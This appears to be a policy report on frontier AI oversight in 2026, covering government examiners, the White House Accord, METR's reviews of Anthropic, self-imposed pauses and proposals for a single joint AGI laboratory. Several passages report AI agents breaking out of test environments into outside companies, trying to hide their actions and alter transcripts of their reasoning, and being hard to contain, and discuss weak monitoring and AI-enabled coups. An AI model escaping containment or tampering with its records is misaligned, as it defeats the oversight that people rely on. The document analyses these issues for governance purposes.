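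The company might also keep quiet about the test and hope the examiners miss it. An engineer who disagreed could tell the examiners on site, which takes less courage than calling a newspaper. If the model is purely commercial, the framework specifies no penalty for the silence. Even for military AI, its penalties are for "resulting harm", so a company that hid the result might pay nothing if no harm followed. SAFE's civil penalties suit this case better because they apply to violations.

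Penalising a company for hiding what it knows also gives it a reason to avoid looking for problems. Having examiners run their own tests reduces that incentive, as does holding the company liable when it recklessly ignores warning signs.

### Do these rules protect the incumbents?

Large AI companies have asked for much of this regulation. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reports critics' warnings that the safety campaign is meant to sideline American companies that favour more open models. A review would be easier for the biggest companies to pass because they already have lawyers, security teams and contacts in Washington. Some safeguards, such as monitoring users or withdrawing a model, also don't work once anyone can download the weights. A high hazard level could therefore rule out a model's open release even if no rule mentions open models.

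The usual reply to the objection that such rules favour large companies is to exempt small ones. A rule that applies only to developers spending more than $1 billion a year on frontier research leaves out nearly every start-up and university, but it still favours the largest companies over a newcomer that has just crossed the threshold. If complying costs $15 million a year, that is 1.5% of the newcomer's research budget, but less than 0.05% of Anthropic's annual computing bill at its recent rate of spending. Waiting a year for a licence can do more damage than this cost, because the newcomer may run out of money first.

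The leading companies do not all seem to want strict rules that would keep rivals out. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises Anthropic's draft for being much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably making it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company trying to shut out competitors would more likely want models to be easy to block. Anthropic's high bar for blocking them looks more like an attempt to protect its own releases, which is understandable after the June directive but is another way for industry to shape the rules in its favour. In September a coalition asked the Senate, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory.

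Writing the standards in Washington doesn't guarantee that officials will enforce them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had stationed at Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank, which the New York Fed denied. Her secret recordings, which journalists published in 2014, suggested that some of her colleagues were reluctant to challenge Goldman.

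AI examiners would face similar pressures, and many could expect to earn far more by joining the company they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. Congress could set a similar limit for AI examiners and make them wait before joining a company they have inspected. It could also require examiners to publish unresolved warnings after a set period, with sensitive details removed. The problem is harder under Anthropic's plan, because a company that pays its evaluators might replace a strict one with a lenient one the following year, even if no payment depends on the result.

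### Can a law define AI that improves AI?

Many people who want to slow AI down worry most about AI that improves AI, since each new model could speed up work on the next. A law would need to define when this begins. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a broad definition would cover ordinary programming there, while a narrow one might not apply until humans did almost none of the work.

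SAFE would leave much of this to CAISI, the government's AI testing body. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources that go into new models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and his colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. An agency can revise its rules faster than Congress can, and the word "meaningful" would give CAISI wide discretion. Developers would want to know in advance, for example, whether approval by an engineer who signs off on 500 changes a day without reading them counts as meaningful oversight.

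A bill introduced in California on 8 December relies on facts that are easier to check. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to a developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and had trained at least one model above a compute threshold. From April 2027, such a company could use only a set share of its computing power for frontier research. It would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a model's weights before using that model to automate its research. During that wait, it could still train and test the model, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, so they are not neutral judges of how well it would work.

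An auditor can check spending against accounts and dates against training records without deciding whether a model can improve itself. The waiting period would also discourage frequent updates, because each change to the weights restarts it. But someone still has to decide what counts as automating AI research. An engineer would probably be allowed to use the new model to fix the company's billing software, but it is less clear whether she could use it to speed up a program that both the billing and training systems rely on. An examiner who can see her work could judge this better than one who sees only the accounts.

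## Outside checks on the laboratories: the White House Accord and the METR reviews

Congress has not yet put examiners inside any AI company, but six American companies have promised the White House that they will check themselves and hire outsiders to check them too. Anthropic has already let a small nonprofit study its internal research. Any plan that leaves frontier AI to a few companies assumes that they are careful and that somebody would notice if they were not. The promises and the first inspections offer some evidence about both assumptions.

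### The accord of 29 September

President Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both own large amounts of computing power, are not among them. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

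- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- a committee of independent board members that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find

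The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. For the board committee, the White House says only that the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone from outside has tested any of its safeguards.

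A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures. The text leaves room for later laws, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start".

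A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and has done so when companies broke their published privacy promises. It might treat a false claim about an independent audit the same way, but a company that openly admits it is late has not deceived the public.

The administration can also apply pressure without a rule. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's first action to an Anthropic test in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model had submitted visa applications. The warning has some force because companies know, after the June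 directive, how much harm the government can do to them at short notice. But it is a poor substitute for a written penalty, because a company can't tell in advance what officials will punish.

### METR's reading of the August risk report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about AI that automates AI research. The report's evidence included a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, but METR thought the survey showed little about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

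The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. One long section covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is METR's assessment of that section. The reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe in July had been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. This is limited reassurance, since Anthropic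 is working hard to make its models more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk, so their agreement with Anthropic is weak evidence of safety. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

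Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and details after hearing the company's comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, but the review agreed with the company's main conclusion, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a really damaging one.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's second project, which went much further. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, or about six months' work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the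 data.

METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and test of success, such as making a slow program run faster. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

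The main measurement used an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

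METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified the finding for the public, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The qualification about well-specified tasks matters because a model can get much better at coding tests without getting much better at deciding which research is worth doing.

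Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, especially for someone who wants AI research to go more slowly, since a good account of how Anthropic works faster would help others do the same. But the same rule would also hide evidence that was merely embarrassing.

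METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted that evidence differently, but they can't examine it.

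### 1.97 is not 2

On the same day METR published a shorter review of what the August report said about automated research. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

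*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

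The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public sentence was literally defensible, but it would have led readers to think the company was further from its threshold than it privately believed. The public learned of the difference because an outsider had read both versions and was free to write about it, which is good evidence that this kind of review is worth having.

Five days later, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. METR's reviews may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Anthropic sets the threshold itself, and the August report included a revised version.

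### The laboratory as a user

METR reviewed internal deployment, the use of models inside the company that makes them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced future systems to be used internally first. A developer can run many copies of a new model before any customer has seen it, give them access to its own code, and have them work on the next model. Project Glasswing's partner list and the June export directive decided which outsiders could use a model. Neither was designed to stop Anthropic from using Mythos for its own research, although the directive did cut off the company's foreign employees. Limiting a model's release therefore places few restrictions on its developer, which is also its most powerful user.

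In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards have to cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases. Anthropic's own analysis supports this argument, since the company claims in its August report that outside use is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than use inside the company.

Models inside a laboratory may also have fewer safeguards than the public versions. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, a Fortune article (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, said that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He also thought the tests companies publish before a release might not reflect how they have actually used the model. OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face, and its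 monitoring did not flag what they were doing. Anthropic's models were running without the usual monitoring when they broke into three companies during tests.

Testers have good reason to switch off safeguards in such a test, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But the test must then be securely contained. The incidents also raise a problem for auditing a laboratory from its records. Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to hide their actions and alter the transcripts of their reasoning, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable".

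On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown that these more powerful models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

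Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that escapes during a test. It would also widen the gap between the company's capabilities and everyone else's. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Pauses that a company can start and end

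Anthropic once committed in its safety policy to pause unilaterally if its precautions fell behind its models. It dropped these commitments in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones set the pace.

In November, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported on 18 November, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), that the organisers also cited the abandoned commitments. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic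 has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

On 30 November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic. The company would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improved security and alignment, though smaller-scale research would continue. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

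These steps burden Anthropic somewhat, and the 14-day wait is a rare example of a developer limiting its own internal use, but the effect may be small. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In August, the group had suggested a nine-month wait, nearly twenty times as long as Anthropic's.

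Gioino reports that OpenAI also stopped training in September, for the second time in three months, after another escape. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people doing something like the job of the accord's second layer, but they lacked the power to make its leaders act on their warnings.

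Even sincere restraint by a developer can be a poor basis for policy. Anthropic began its delay voluntarily and can end it early, just as it chose to drop the commitments in February.

### A public record of escapes

In October, 420 scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Dan Boneh, signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They note that the break-ins can be seen as failures of alignment or as irresponsible lapses in ordinary computer security, and they want work on both. They also want developers to keep models with strong hacking abilities disconnected from the internet by default until containment improves.

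They also want an international body to set standards for tests that do need a connection. Developers would have to report every security incident in which containment failed, and the body would record the reports and eventually publish them. The White House task force has also told laboratories to report incidents, but a laboratory in London or Beijing would learn from those reports only if someone published them.

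Anthropic's experience shows why a company's own search may not be enough. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests in July and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

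The fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months, and it came to light partly because an outsider had asked for the files. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Any other developer that used this partner would have wanted to know in January. A register could pass on such a warning quickly, but only if the company had noticed the incident.

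### What an auditor needs

A useful audit needs access, independence, the right to publish and some way to make the company act. METR had considerable access, and it learned far more from reading private data and interviewing staff than from the risk report alone. Still, two and a half people can't watch a company that produces hundreds of millions of transcripts, and Anthropic can withdraw its permission.

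METR's independence is more contested. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay responds to Amodei's promise in September to give embedded evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", an arrangement he compared to bank supervision. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people she had lived with or dated.

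METR's record is a partial answer, since it published three critical reviews in six months and each disagreed with Anthropic about something important. It also takes no fee, which makes it more independent in one respect than an ordinary corporate auditor. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company, and it approved accounts that were badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by making board committees responsible for hiring auditors, banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and creating a body to inspect the auditors. The AI accord includes a board committee but no such inspector.

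*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes something closer to that system. The government would authorise and oversee several competing private bodies, which would certify developers that volunteered. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The plan would regulate the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Unlike the accord, it gives developers a reason to want certification. But the protection covers misuse by customers, and no customer was involved in the 2026 break-ins.

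An auditor's right to publish matters less if the verdict has consequences. Financial auditors also keep most of what they see confidential, but the public can see whether they approved the accounts, and a company whose auditor refuses will have trouble selling its shares. METR could publish its conclusions, with much of the evidence removed, but Anthropic doesn't need METR's approval to train or use a model.

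METR also cannot stop any work. Under the accord, the outside auditor reports to the board committee, so the power to halt a training run stays with the company's directors. Some of the bills in Congress would give that power to officials and place examiners on site at the companies. Until one of them passes, an evaluator who finds a serious danger can only warn the company. Under the terms of METR's October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of such a warning.

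## One joint laboratory: MAGIC and the US-led allied partnership

By late 2026 several American companies were competing to build the most capable model, and outside evaluators such as METR could warn them but had no power to stop them. Some researchers would replace this competition with a single project, controlled by governments, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed one laboratory for the whole world and a ban on similar work everywhere else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield wrote in 2024 and posted in 2025, set out a more gradual plan. The United States and its allies would begin with one shared training run and might later absorb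 the companies' own projects.

### The world's only advanced AI laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model may become dangerous during training. They conclude that someone must monitor the training and be able to stop it, and that this requires a single facility. They want it to be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collective, meaning that many countries support it and share the benefits.

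To make the laboratory exclusive, they suggest two compute thresholds. A training run that reached the lower one, the Frontier Threshold, would need close monitoring, reports and regular audits by the country where it took place. Training above the higher one, the Horizon Threshold, would be illegal by default outside MAGIC. Cloud companies, which rent computing power to most AI developers, would have to block illegal runs, and member states would check each other's enforcement. They suggest setting the limit for this block at 10²⁴ operations, which a thousand H100 chips would reach in about a month. GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained the year before, took about 20 times as many.

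The limit would have to fall over time, as Hausenloy and colleagues accept, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the limit after five years would have to be about 4 × 10²¹ operations, only twice what OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. A single H100 chip could perform that many operations in four months. Cloud companies can easily notice a customer who rents a thousand chips, but they would struggle to police everyone who rents one.

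Member states would also keep a directory of advanced AI chips and refuse to export the chips, their designs or the machines that make them to any country that stayed outside the agreement or broke it. This looked manageable in 2023, when Lennart Heim, who studies computing power, estimated that probably about 30 organisations could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them easier to understand and to limit. Once they had a provably safe model that matched existing abilities, they would slowly build more capable ones. If they couldn't prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The wait could be long, since nobody knows how to prove a large neural network safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they lack substantial evidence for safer designs, such as Cognitive Emulation,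 a research programme of Conjecture, the AI company where Miotti worked. In practice, the laboratory might therefore serve mainly as a pause on frontier AI.

The site would have no connection to the internet, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting it in a neutral country such as Singapore. Scientists would work in separate groups, under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Miotti and Akash Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) adds security clearances and regular searches for weaknesses in the laboratory's defences. The MAGIC paper cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb and had about 130,000 workers at its peak, as evidence that a big project can keep a secret. It is a poor example, because although the project hid the bomb from the public, Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

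Any country could join by treaty, and the United States and China might lead the way. The laboratory's first products would be scientific, such as successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Every member could have this knowledge because it is easy to copy. Later the laboratory might build safe general-purpose systems that could do much of the paid work people do, and members would have to divide the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues want an equitable division but give no formula. Countries will find it harder to agree on how to divide money than on sharing a protein database, because a larger share for one member leaves less for the others.

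Members wouldn't automatically see the research. Most countries would take part only in the ban, while a small international group of vetted scientists did the sensitive work. Even safety findings might stay secret, because some could also be used to build more powerful AI. For example, a way to get the same ability from a smaller network could be used to make the largest networks much more capable.

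Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries with most of the leading developers would ban large training runs at home, and that these bans would lead to a treaty. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue. They cite as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, under which countries gave up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, while countries joining MAGIC would have to stop before they had a substitute and hope that its scientists found one.

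### Four institutions and a supply of chips

Belfield's plan has four parts:

- national regulation, under which a developer would tell its government before a training run above about 10²⁶ operations, and might eventually need approval
- an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would set common safety standards, monitor and perhaps inspect AI projects, and help other countries benefit from AI
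- a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards
- a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, which would carry out frontier training runs itself

The agency would tell exporters which countries may buy chips, and countries would have a reason to admit its inspectors because they need the chips. The inspectors would still need a way to check what the owners do with them.

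Chips make a good incentive because frontier developers need them and can't usefully stockpile them. New generations appear so often that a country cut off from purchases would soon fall behind. Chips also have few suppliers. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, in the United States and allied countries such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, while each sensitive item in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

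The same pressure gives excluded countries a reason to smuggle chips, make their own or find methods that need fewer of them. Belfield thinks smuggling has been limited so far and China is years, if not decades, from making such chips independently. He also argues that the agreement would treat China better than existing export controls do, because it would offer a way to regain access. But he expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, so it is unclear how China could earn that access.

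### From a pilot project to a near-monopoly

The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. Members agree on money, company partners and a site. They order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because other customers have already bought the current one.
2. They build a data centre and train one frontier model, with safety tests before, during and after.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they build a larger data centre for each new generation of chips, roughly every one or two years.
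4. They absorb the remaining private and national projects.
5. They make agreements with adversaries.

After the pilot run, people in member countries could use the model through a central service. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access. Belfield compares this to a central plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. The comparison makes the plan look safer than it is, because inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

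The fourth phase would affect existing companies most. Belfield would not ban private training runs, but chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership, which would pass them on when the next generation arrived. Companies outside the partnership could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's, but those that wanted to train a frontier model would find this hard to distinguish from a ban. Belfield calls it a major intervention in the market and accepts that it would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one.

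Belfield rules out a joint project with China because the risk of espionage is too high. China might then fear that the partnership would use advanced AI against it, and respond with cyberattacks, a blockade or even threats to bomb data centres. The partnership could partly reassure China by sharing edited safety assessments, and later by allowing inspections like those in nuclear arms treaties. Belfield thinks the allies' presence would also help, since an American president could hardly talk several governments and companies into a surprise attack without the plan leaking.

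The United States could also try all this alone, but Belfield argues against it. Allies could share the cost, and they control things the United States needs, including ASML's chipmaking machines in the Netherlands and TSMC's factories in Taiwan. If Washington excluded them, they could in theory withhold these and start a rival project, though countries that rely on American military protection would hesitate. A project whose leaders have to justify their decisions to several governments is also less likely to do something reckless. The cost argument now looks weaker than the others. Belfield thought the largest data centres might eventually cost more than any company could pay, but investors have so far provided enough money, as Anthropic's computing bill shows.

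### Who would decide

Belfield considers consensus, simple majorities and votes weighted by contribution, but he expects the US government to fear deadlock or being outvoted under each of them. More likely, it would decide after telling or consulting its allies, who could object or leave. One of his precedents is the F-35 fighter programme, in which American allies pay different amounts and get different levels of access. He notes that the programme is also notorious for delays and overspending. An ally that left the AI partnership could take back its money and perhaps its chipmaking machines, but not the model, which would be in an American data centre.

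American security agencies would guard that data centre. Belfield rates the security needed on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. When he wrote, no AI company had reached level 3, which is enough to stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. Keeping out a determined state takes level 4 or 5. At those levels, researchers might work in cramped rooms with no windows or phones, answer questions about their debts, drug use and sex lives, and need permission to attend a conference abroad. Belfield expects this to slow research and drive people away.

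William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has tried to give allies more than a right to object. His plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying it or choosing its basic aims would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders.

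Half the data centres would be in the United States, so MacAskill also worries that the US government might seize them. The leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down. Each country would also hold part of the encrypted weights, though he says this depends on whether the encryption is technically feasible. Even if it is, a computer ordinarily has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the computer might copy the model then.

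| | MAGIC | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that joins the ban; the US and China could lead | The US and democratic allies, without China | Nine founders; others, including China, may join |
| Voting | No rule proposed | The US probably decides after consulting | 52% for the US, with a higher bar for major decisions |
| Security | An isolated site in a neutral country | A site in the US, guarded by US agencies | Data centres in several countries, with the weights split among founders |
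| Staff | Scientists from around the world, under close surveillance | People who pass strict government vetting | Mainly employees of the companies that win contracts |
| Existing companies | May train only smaller models | Join, or wait for older chips | Work under contract, or stop frontier training |

### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the case for merging western AGI projects. They found it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but their best guess was that it would be bad overall because it would concentrate too much power.

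Companies that fear losing to a rival have a reason to skimp on safety, and a single project removes the western rivals. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but think the gain may be small, because teams inside one project can race each other and a regulator could restrain separate companies. Competition also does some good, because companies examine each other's models, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and publish safety research to look responsible. Hadshar and Davidson thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the harmful kind of racing, but two years later Congress had still not done so, which weakens that part of their argument.

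A merger could ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling its chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying harder to steal American models. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it hard to defend a pause.

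Supporters of a single project argue from probability. If each of five independent projects has a 2% chance of building a system that escapes control with disastrous results, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10%, compared with 2% for a single project. But this assumes that the single project makes no more attempts than each of the five would have made. If it used everyone's chips to make five attempts, each as risky as before, the total risk would again be nearly 10%, so merging the projects reduces the risk only if the combined project makes fewer attempts or more careful ones.

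Bureaucracy and the loss of competition might also slow the work. Hadshar and Davidson consider this a risk because China could catch up. Someone who thinks AI is improving faster than anyone can make it safe would see the delay as a main reason to support the plan.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and a thief who got in could take the only leading model and the methods behind it. Some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to break into than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, though they say they are not experts. They think a merger would do more to protect models from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to attack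 a well-guarded project and would have more reason to try.

Safety research could also suffer from having only one laboratory. If its leaders chose a bad way to check what a model is trying to do, no rival would be trying a different one. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that more research groups would probably make faster progress. They suggest MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though this would weaken security somewhat.

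### The danger of concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about what the people in charge of the project could do. A project with no competitor wouldn't need to sell its best models, so everyone else might have much weaker ones. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would also probably work closely with the president, which would give the same few people control of both the most capable AI and the powers of the state.

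In 2025 the two of them and Lukas Finnveden explained in more detail how this could lead to a coup. Anyone who seizes power today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI can do their jobs, a leader needs only AI that obeys. The leader could openly demand its loyalty, have engineers secretly make it loyal, or keep the best models from anyone who might resist.

Careful design might reduce the danger. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that may only pre-train models and test their safety, and that must share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. But they doubt that such rules would last. A company that overcharges or hoards its models loses customers to rivals, but a monopoly has no rivals, so somebody else would have to be strong enough to stop it from dropping its own rules.

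MacAskill hopes that a coalition could do this, because leaders who fear each other will insist on checks and a would-be dictator would have to win over or deceive several governments. He tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies to both a purely American project and regulated private companies, though he worries about bureaucracy and bad decisions. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved very quickly. It argues that the founders should therefore adopt only temporary rules, so that they don't settle how the world is governed before anyone else has a say.

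Belfield's partnership offers weaker protection. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the allied project's first place on resisting misuse depends on allies being able to restrain the United States. Under the voting arrangement he expects, they could do little except leave.

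The US government's conduct in 2026, including its secret criteria for trusted partners and the June directive, somewhat supports the worry about power. Customers who lost Fable 5 could turn to another company, but they would have had no comparable alternative if a single project had made the only frontier model.

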